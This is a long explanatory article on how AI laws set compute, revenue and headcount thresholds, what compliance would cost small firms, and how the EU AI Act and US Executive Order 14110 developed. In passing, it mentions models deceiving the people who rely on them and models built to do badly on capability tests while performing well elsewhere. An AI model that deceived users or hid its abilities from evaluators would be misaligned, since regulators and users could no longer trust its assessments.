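# Regulatory thresholds and exemptions for smaller AI developers

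## How AI laws decide which developers they cover

Most governments that regulate artificial intelligence take a risk-based approach, which places stricter duties on the makers and users of products that could do more harm. A risk-based law would require a great deal of a company that supplies diagnostic software to a hospital and almost nothing of one that makes a spam filter, even if the two products use similar mathematics. The United States, 27 other countries and the European Union endorsed this approach in the Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

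To sort developers this way, legislators need a test that a company can apply to itself and a court can check, so they usually pick a number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that the state's governor convened, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. American law has many such rules. Businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue fall below a coverage threshold in the Fair Labor Standards Act and so avoid its record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

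AI laws mostly set their thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, lists the main ones. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, ten times as many, and California keeps its strictest rules for developers that also have revenue above $500 million.

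### Uses, models and companies

A numerical threshold only makes sense once legislators have decided whether to regulate how people use AI, the model itself, or the company that builds it.

Under a rule based on uses, an employer has a duty, for example, if it screens job applicants with software. The size of the software hardly matters, because a crude scoring program can discriminate as thoroughly as an advanced one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that bias in hiring, education or public services comes largely from how people apply a system, so the law should be based on the type of application, and a threshold based on training compute will usually be irrelevant. Medical devices are similar, since regulators worry about a wrong diagnosis however much the program cost to train.

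General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into products that the developer never sees. Some feared harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, depend on what the model can do. Others, such as a model deceiving the people who rely on it, arise in training, and users are unlikely to detect them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that rules on use come too late for these risks.

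They also think rules on the uses of AI cover too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs, loans or insurance. The bill's definition of a decision included the small choices that lead up to a large one. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might therefore have had to do an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The drafters exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, which is understandable because a rule on uses applies to everyone who uses the system.

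Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies at the frontier, much as the law regulates banks, partly because some dangers do not come from any single model. For example, a developer might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

### What a law can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible threshold measures into four groups: properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the finished model, and its impact on the public. It also considers when each measure can first be determined, how hard it is to measure, and whether anyone outside the company can verify it. Outside verification matters because an earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and the result was "widespread null compliance".

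The table applies these tests to the seven measures that matter most in AI law.

| Measure | What it tracks | When the figure exists | Who outside the company can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (total arithmetic operations) | Scale of the training run and, roughly, the model's ability | As an estimate before training; exactly once training ends | Cloud companies that rent out the chips |
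| Training cost | The developer's resources, at that year's chip prices | As a budget before training; exactly once training ends | Auditors with access to the accounts |
| Research spending | Whether a company is competing at the frontier | As a plan at the start of the year; exactly at its end | Auditors and tax authorities |
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After the financial year closes | Auditors and tax authorities |
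| Headcount | Staff available for compliance work | At any time | Labour and tax authorities |
| Number of users | Reach, and so the damage if the model fails | Only after release | Market researchers, in part |
| Tested capability | What the model can do, dangerous tasks included | During and after training | Independent testers with access to the model |

The metrics most closely tied to actual harm, such as the number of users, tend to be available only after a model is released. A threshold based on users doesn't help a legislator who wants developers to screen their training data, because developers learn they have crossed it long after choosing the data. Users are also hard to count for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

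Tested capability may well be the natural basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but it has two weaknesses as a way to decide which developers a law covers. First, a developer can choose tests that make its model look less capable, or build a model that does badly on the tests but well elsewhere. Heim and Koessler rate capability tests low to medium for resistance to evasion, and training compute high. Second, companies have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law, which is the greater concern for Ball and Ramakrishnan.

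Courts are familiar with financial measures, but these are a poor guide to how powerful a developer's model is. A laboratory with a powerful system and nothing yet on sale has almost no revenue. Research spending is a better guide, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced, broadly capable models. A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting that spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

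Another possible measure is pretraining loss, a score for how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the developer Anthropic, discusses it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a basis for limits that developers would set on themselves. Kaplan notes that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward to write code and solve scientific problems.

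### Counting training compute

Most AI thresholds count training compute, so the arithmetic is worth having. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single arithmetic step such as an addition. A rule of thumb gives the total:

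C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because the computer performs about six operations per parameter for each training token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

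6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is almost four times the European threshold but well below the American one. Small models can fall far below both. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts the training compute of Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the paper counts only those active parameters.

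Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10^25 operations would take roughly a thousand such chips a year. They estimate that renting the compute would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming optimistic 2024 prices and excluding salaries and experiments. Because of these costs, a compute threshold exempts smaller developers automatically, without mentioning firm size, as Toner and Fist observe in *Regulating the AI Frontier*. The exemption weakens over time because the compute that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, by the estimate that Heim and Koessler use.

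Proposals differ on which computation to count. The rule of thumb covers pre-training, the long first stage on bulk text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of the total when the EU drafted its law. Developers have since moved more of the work into later stages and into generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would still count only pre-training, partly because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to recount each time. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything the project used, including abandoned branches, because developers will otherwise leave out large parts of their work. It exempts only activities undertaken solely to reduce risks to society. Two states with the same threshold but different counting rules could disagree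 about whether their laws cover a given model.

### What crossing a line does

Two laws can use the same number and do quite different things with it. A line can have any of four legal effects.

A full exemption means that a developer below the threshold has no duties under the law. The $500,000 threshold in American labour law works this way for record-keeping. So does the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law on frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more compute than that.

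Some laws reduce smaller companies' duties without exempting them entirely. American workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, but those businesses must still run a safe workplace. Under California's revenue test, a developer that has trained a frontier model and earns less than $500 million is likewise still covered by the law, with fewer obligations.

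A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from a fact unless the developer proves otherwise. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The developer may present evidence that the model does not, but bears the burden of proof.

A threshold can also trigger a closer examination of a model without deciding anything about it. The US Environmental Protection Agency handles contaminated sites this way, carrying out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a pollutant exceeds a set value.

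Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an "initial filter" because the link between compute and danger is indirect and imprecise. More compute tends to improve a model's prediction of text, better prediction tends to make the model more capable, and greater capability tends to increase risk. They think such a crude measure can justify requiring developers to notify the regulator and test the model, but usually not costly, permanent restrictions, which should wait for the test results.

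Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A compute threshold identifies models that warrant closer scrutiny. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is tolerable. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. They argue that risk thresholds are in principle the right basis for decisions, but that nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model with anything like that precision. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

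### The two errors

Risk increases gradually, so any fixed threshold will cover some harmless models (over-inclusion) and miss some dangerous ones (under-inclusion). Over-inclusion makes developers pay for audits and reports that protect nobody, and it takes up the time of regulators with few technical staff. Under-inclusion lets dangerous models reach the public without the scrutiny the law is meant to provide.

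A low threshold provides a margin of safety but burdens many developers who turn out to pose no danger, while a high one focuses attention on the few largest models and may miss risky models below it. Toner and Fist describe two ways to soften this tradeoff. Legislators can set a high threshold and add criteria that cover some models below it, or set a low threshold and let companies show that they should be exempt.

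Compute thresholds get harder to set over time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. This is a reason to lower the threshold, since models below it will soon match today's frontier models. But better methods and cheaper chips also let smaller companies and universities train models that only the largest companies could once afford, so anyone who wants to exempt them has a reason to raise it. The 10^26 threshold already shows signs of being both too low and too high. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030, far more than the handful it was meant to cover, while Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used less compute.

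Companies also change their behavior to stay below legal thresholds. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist point out that many people and businesses split large payments into smaller ones to avoid reaching that figure. An AI developer might similarly stay below a threshold by choosing a favorable way to count whatever the law measures.

### Small firms and low-risk models

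Exemptions can be meant to spare small firms or low-risk models, and much of the argument over them confuses these two aims. Small firms have a good case for relief because some compliance costs are fixed. A written safety plan, for example, takes about as much work at a company of twenty people as at one of twenty thousand, so the burden is far heavier for the smaller company. This case for relief has nothing to do with whether the firm's model is safe. A low-risk model deserves light treatment regardless of who built it.

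*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against using firm size as a proxy for risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models as a small organisation, and the report notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may also count as relatively small on conventional measures such as headcount. A headcount threshold could miss companies like these and cover an established manufacturer that is only trying out AI. Size and risk go together only while dangerous abilities are expensive to develop. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens that link because it passes on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

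The report recommends matching the measure to the purpose. A legislator who wants to help startups can use headcount or revenue, and one who fears misuse should look at test results. Most legislators want both, so they combine measures, and coverage then depends heavily on whether a developer must exceed every threshold or just one. If the heaviest duties apply only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, a small company with a very powerful model is exempt from them. Applying those duties to developers above either threshold would cover that company, but also a large one whose models are harmless.

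## 2021 and 2022: the first European drafts and the cost of compliance for small firms

The first draft of Europe's AI law had no compute threshold, and its heaviest duties applied to companies of every size. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published it in April 2021 and based the rules on what people use AI for. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, such as a medical device, or if its use was on a list that included assessing students and job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system had to control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and meet standards of accuracy and security.

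The European Commission consulted the public in 2020 and received 1,215 responses, 222 of them from individual companies, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum*. About two-fifths of those companies were SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises), which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million. Most respondents preferred risk-based rules to rules for all AI.

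### Help in place of an exemption

The main measure for small firms was priority access to regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan, before putting it on sale. The company learns what the law requires while the design is still cheap to change, and the regulator observes the technology directly. The law still applies inside the sandbox. Under the proposal, participants remained liable for harm to other people and had to suspend testing if they could not reduce a serious risk. However, a project that served an important public interest, such as public health, could reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

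Priority access to sandboxes is of little use to small firms in countries that have none, and the proposal only encouraged member states to set them up. The final law made them compulsory, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2027 as the date by which each country should have one running.

Small firms would also pay lower fees for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. Notified bodies, the organisations that EU governments authorise to inspect products, would have to reduce their fees in proportion to a firm's size and market. Only firms that needed outside assessment would have benefited, and providers of most of the listed high-risk systems would have assessed themselves. Outside assessment was mainly for regulated products and for remote biometric identification, which recognises people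 at a distance. Member states would also have to run information campaigns for small firms and, where appropriate, open a channel for their questions.

The proposal did make one very narrow exemption from its high-risk category, for credit-scoring software that a small provider put into service for its own use.

### Why a product-safety law covers small makers

The Commission modelled the high-risk rules on EU product-safety law. Under that law, the maker of a toy or a machine must show that it meets common requirements and attach the CE mark, and can then sell it in every member state. The requirements apply whatever the maker's size, because a badly made toy from a small workshop can choke a child as easily as one from a large factory. Software that rejects job applicants unfairly can likewise do the same harm whether its developer is small or large.

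A size exemption would also have undermined the mark. National authorities let marked products in because the mark indicates that they meet the same rules everywhere. Exempt AI firms would have had to either sell without the mark, and lose easy access to the rest of the European market, or use a mark from which buyers could learn little. An exemption would also have been impractical for AI inside other products. Small makers of medical devices already go through conformity assessment, and the Commission wanted inspectors to check the AI as part of that process. If small firms had been exempt from the AI rules, inspectors would have checked their devices but not the software inside them.

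This is an argument against letting a small firm sell a system that does not meet the safety requirements. It is compatible with lighter paperwork or cheaper procedures, and most of the relief the EU later considered was procedural.

### What the Commission's researchers expected compliance to cost

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the costs of compliance in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Commission. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They also read 408 position papers from the consultation and found fewer complaints about cost than one might expect. At least 46 mentioned compliance costs, while at least 74 objected to the definition of high risk.

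They used the Standard Cost Model, which European governments commonly use to price regulation. It breaks each legal duty into tasks, assigns each task a number of hours according to its difficulty, and multiplies the hours by a wage. The hours came from tables that the German government uses for this purpose. The wage was €32 an hour, the EU average for information and communication. The researchers applied the method to an imaginary AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, and got these results:

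| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17 percent of the development cost. It assumes a company does none of this already. Since most companies do test their software and keep some records, Renda and colleagues expected the added cost to be around 36 percent lower by 2025, or roughly €18,700. But the estimate may be too low. Experts at the team's workshops said nobody could hire AI specialists for €32 an hour, and the researchers left out legal advice, which small firms more often have to buy from outside.

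Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of a quality management system separately. This is a company's written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting its products, and once set up, it can be used for all of them. They estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and take a first product through assessment, and then €71,400 a year, mostly for the salary of one full-time employee to look after the system. A company that already had such a system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and certify a product.

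People quoted these figures most in the debate that followed, but the evidence behind them is thin. They come from two interviews with one expert at Philips, who drew on experience with medical devices. The researchers showed the numbers to a workshop, where six of eleven respondents thought them the most realistic. The estimate assumes that a notified body audits the company and reviews its product, which makes up €68,100 to €105,150 of the initial cost. Under the Commission's proposal, most providers of the listed high-risk systems would assess themselves and avoid this expense.

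The Commission's own published estimates were much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for a €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records that the board, an internal body that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, first gave a negative opinion, partly because it could not tell whether fixed costs would keep SMEs out of the market. The board approved a revised version in March 2021 but still had much the same concern. It noted that the Commission had not clearly justified its cost figures or given their sources, and asked it to explain why they differed from the supporting study.

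### The €30 billion estimate

In July 2021, the Washington think tank ITIF published a separate estimate by its Center for Data Innovation, based on the same research (ITIF, 2021). The Center calculated that the law would add 17 percent to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It also warned that a small business could expect to pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk product.

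The researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They pointed out that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which they had assumed to be 10 percent of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The Center had also treated whole sectors, such as education and finance, as high-risk, when the proposal covered only particular applications within them, such as systems that assess students or decide admissions.

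CEPS was right that €30 billion was too high. The original study's yearly cost estimates for Europe from 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, including conformity assessment and assuming fast growth in AI investment. The total also assumes that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, which CEPS acknowledged was a guess. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent, and even at 15 percent the total would be far below €30 billion.

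The Center's €400,000 estimate is harder to dismiss. According to Tech Monitor, an EU official rejected it, saying the Center had confused the Commission's impact assessment with the supporting study. CEPS thought the Center had added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but Renda and colleagues had done the same addition and arrived at €401,450 for the first year. Their figure was for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system, while the Center, by Tech Monitor's account, meant businesses with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a firm of 50, the study estimated €216,000 to €319,000. The Center therefore overstated the cost for such firms by at least a quarter, though the study's estimate is still very large for a company of that size.

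### The same cost in a small and a large firm

To estimate costs for smaller companies, Renda and colleagues divided them into a fixed part, which every company pays, and a variable part that grows with the number of staff:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

For a company with no quality management system, the fixed items cost between €167,100 and €235,625 in the first year. The table uses the lower figure to compare a firm of 10 people with one of 1,000. It assumes that each employee costs €62,400 a year, the full-time equivalent of the study's hourly wage.

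| | 10 employees | 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | €167,100 | €167,100 |
| Fixed cost per employee | €16,710 | €167 |
| Annual payroll | €624,000 | €62.4 million |
| Fixed cost as a share of payroll | 27% | 0.3% |

The small firm's costs are a hundred times higher relative to its payroll. In later years it pays only the annual costs of €71,400, but these still equal 11 percent of its payroll.

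The comparison leaves out the variable part of the cost, and including it narrows the gap. If the formula held for 1,000 employees (the researchers meant it for firms of up to 100), the large firm would pay about €1,140 per employee in total and the small one about €17,700, roughly 15 times as much. The largest fixed item in the lower estimate is a full-time employee at every company to oversee the quality management system, but a ten-person firm with one product seems unlikely to need that much oversight.

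Fixed costs matter most to companies deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that earned a 20 percent margin on a €170,000 system would have to sell about five of them to recover a fixed cost of €167,100. An established company with dozens of customers would hardly notice, but a startup that expected three or four would do better to build something else. Some of the companies Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid high-risk products for this reason. Buyers would then have one fewer product to choose from, even though the startup's product might have been perfectly safe.

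An alternative to exempting small firms is to lower the fixed cost of compliance. Participants in the study's workshops suggested shared platforms that would let several small firms split the cost of a quality management system. Published technical standards should also help, because a company can follow them instead of working out what the law requires. These standards have been slow to arrive, and the first, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

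### The Council's exemption of December 2022

The Council, where member state governments negotiate EU laws, agreed its own version of the AI Act in December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lists several concessions to small companies, including lower maximum fines and simpler technical documentation. Unlike the Commission's draft, it also adds duties for general-purpose AI and exempts some small firms from part of the law.

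The Commission had tied its rules to a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose system doesn't have one. A company could therefore sell a language model without any high-risk duties, and whoever turned it into recruitment software would have to meet them all. The Council decided to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems too. It left the details to a later implementing act, which the Commission would adopt under the supervision of national governments after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council's final draft is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

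Article 55a of the Council's text exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from these general-purpose requirements if they had no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Two companies are linked if one controls the other, for example through a majority of the voting rights. They are partners if one holds at least 25 percent of the other without controlling it, although venture capital funds can hold more than 25 percent without becoming partners.

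The Council's condition about linked companies prevented a large technology company from moving its model into a subsidiary with 40 employees and claiming the exemption. The Commission's 2003 recommendation defining SMEs distinguishes independent firms from linked ones for the same reason, to exclude groups with more economic power than a genuine SME. But the Council's condition was stricter than the usual definition. Normally a firm adds its related companies' staff and turnover to its own, and still counts as an SME if the total is small enough. Under Article 55a, a startup of 30 people that owned another company of five would have lost the exemption.

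Even so, an independent laboratory with 200 employees would have been exempt however powerful its model. The exemption would also have created difficulties for other small firms. A company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model needs to know how the developer trained and tested it. If the developer is exempt and provides no documentation, the company has to investigate the model itself or choose a larger supplier. The final Act dropped this exemption.

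Article 55a also exempted microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 employees and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, from having a quality management system. They still had to manage risks and report serious incidents, and the condition about related companies applied to them too. The ten-person firm in the table would have had one employee too many to qualify. The final law only lets microenterprises use a simplified system. Small lenders and insurers also benefited from the negotiations. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reported that a late draft put software for pricing health and life insurance on the high-risk list but exempted micro and small companies that used it to sell their own policies.

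### How firms responded to earlier laws

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, which makes France a useful case for studying the effects of a headcount threshold. At that size, for example, a company must set up a works council and follow more demanding procedures to dismiss a group of workers. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. Some that were productive enough to grow had evidently stayed small to avoid the rules.

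The economists estimated from the size of this bulge that the rules cost companies above the line the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to the whole economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, assuming that French wages do not fall easily. The estimated loss is 1.3 percent if wages are fully flexible. The bulge is plain in the data, but the estimates of economy-wide losses depend a good deal on the model. Small firms benefited because they escaped the rules and faced less competition from larger firms.

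The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is a test of the opposite approach, because it made few concessions to small companies. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run. This estimate does not include the value of the privacy that people gained.

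*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) compares which suppliers of services such as advertising and audience measurement more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. A week later, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

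### What carries over to AI developers

The app study is the closest match for small companies that make high-risk AI systems. Like app developers, these companies have to pay for compliance before they know whether a product will sell. I still expect a smaller effect, because the GDPR covered almost every app that handled personal data, while the AI Act's high-risk rules cover perhaps a tenth of AI systems. Another reason is that a recruitment tool sold to employers usually brings in more money than a free app. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so even in late 2026 the only figures for their cost are forecasts.

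The French evidence needs more care when applied to AI developers. A manufacturer that stays at 49 employees gives up output, which limits how many firms will do it. An AI developer such as DeepSeek can do a great deal with a small staff, so it would give up less by staying below a headcount threshold. Economists would also struggle to detect firms gathering just below a compute threshold, because only a handful of developers train models near the frontier, whereas in France they had a whole country's companies to count.

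The fixed-cost argument is weak for those developers. The top of the study's range for fixed compliance costs, €235,625, would be a few percent of the computing cost Heim and Koessler expected for a training run of 10^25 operations, and well under one percent for a run of 10^26. Duties designed for frontier models may cost more, but a company that can pay for such a run can usually pay for a safety plan too.

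The findings on website suppliers are the most relevant to the Council's exemption. Websites dropped small suppliers to limit their own legal risk. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has a similar reason to prefer a large developer with complete documentation, because it remains responsible for the finished product even if the model's developer is exempt. An exemption would save a small model developer compliance costs, but the developer might also lose customers.

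## 2023: how the European Union settled on a line at 10^25 operations

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the European Union had no agreed rules for the kind of model behind it. National governments were about to leave the details of their rules on general-purpose AI to a later act. The European Parliament took six months longer to settle its own version of the AI Act, which gave it time to consider these models. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a law that regulates models as well as uses. It includes a training compute threshold that none of the three institutions had put in its opening text.

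### Parliament's rules for foundation models

The Commission's 2021 draft tied its rules to a system's intended purpose, but the models behind chatbots do not have one. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, calls the draft's list of uses too static for the AI of 2023.

*Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes Parliament's attempts to fix this. In March 2023 the two members in charge of the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk. Parliament then moved to separate rules for "foundation models", Stanford University's term for models that learn from broad data and can be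 adapted to many tasks. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models.

Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023. The new Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whatever its risk category, as Tech Policy Press points out. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that a machine had made the content, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

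These duties went well beyond normal practice at the time. Stanford researchers checked the main developers against the proposal's requirements and found that most fell short, because they rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing or how people used their models.

### Tiers by compute and by users

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission began private negotiations that summer. Some governments thought Article 28b was too broad. At a meeting on 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested a two-tier compromise, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and some would face further duties such as outside audits.

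Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, expanded this into three tiers for the next meeting, on 24 October. The European AI Forum, an industry association, describes the plan in its statement *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The first tier put transparency duties on all foundation models. The second added duties for "very capable" models, which a compute threshold would identify. The third covered widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered business or retail users.

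The European AI Forum and three developers, among them the German language-model company Aleph Alpha, rejected the compute threshold in their joint statement. They claimed that the number of operations has no correlation with what a model can do, that the figure would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. The first claim is too strong, since more compute tends to make models more capable. The statement also defined the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, not the size of a training run. But the signatories were right that the figure would need updating. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 2023 line within months.

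Their alternative was to divide models by openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would need regular testing by approved outsiders before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have favored large open developers as well as small ones, and exempted a dangerous model as long as its developer published it with the required documents.

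Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models accepted the two tiers but wanted to define the upper one by a model's demonstrated effect on society, using figures such as the number of paying customers, of applications built on the model, or of people who use those applications (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Because counting is difficult when anyone can download a model, they proposed that every company building on a model declare which one it used, much as scientists cite papers, so that the authorities could add up the declarations. They left the threshold to the AI Office, the new regulator planned within the Commission, because so little was known about how widely people used each model.

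### The American order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while the European talks were still under way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the order's reporting rules. A company had to notify the federal government if it was training, or planned to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, as did cloud companies whose foreign customers bought enough computing for such a run.

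The order's duties were mild compared with Parliament's. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) describes the order's duties as telling the government about a system and showing the work done to test it. The order did not require a license or forbid anyone from releasing a model.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than 10^26. Specialized biological models generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose ones, so the higher threshold would have missed all of them. The drawback of a low threshold is that many more laboratories can afford to cross it. The link between compute and ability is also less well established in biology, where the quality of the data matters more.

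In early 2024 one model appeared to exceed the biological threshold, and no publicly known model had reached 10^26. The order's drafters had aimed at future systems. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, at 2.2 × 10^25 operations, so reaching 10^26 would have taken about four and a half times as much compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary and objects that some existing models were good enough for harmful uses. That would be a serious fault in a rule about safeguards, but it matters less for a reporting rule meant to warn the government before the next generation of models arrived.

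In July 2023, a prominent paper on regulating frontier models gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. The order's drafters may have taken the figure from that paper, but the match alone does not prove it.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois later wrote its threshold of 10^26 operations into their own laws.

### France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct

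After the meeting of 24 October, the EU negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers. Within three weeks, several governments, including France and Germany, had come out against tiers, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported. Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting, and with European elections due in June 2024, there was some danger that the whole law would fail.

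By 20 November France, Germany and Italy had agreed on a joint paper, an informal document known as a non-paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed what they called untested norms. According to a Reuters report quoted by TechInformed, they argued that the law deals with "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people apply it.

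Under the code, developers would publish model cards, which are short technical documents about each model. According to Agence Europe, the cards would contain general information, intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would draw up guidelines. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the commitments would cover both large and small developers but bind only companies that signed up, and would carry no penalties at first.

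The three governments wanted to spare all developers, including OpenAI and Google, rather than just small ones, and they defended this mainly by pointing to Europe's own industry.

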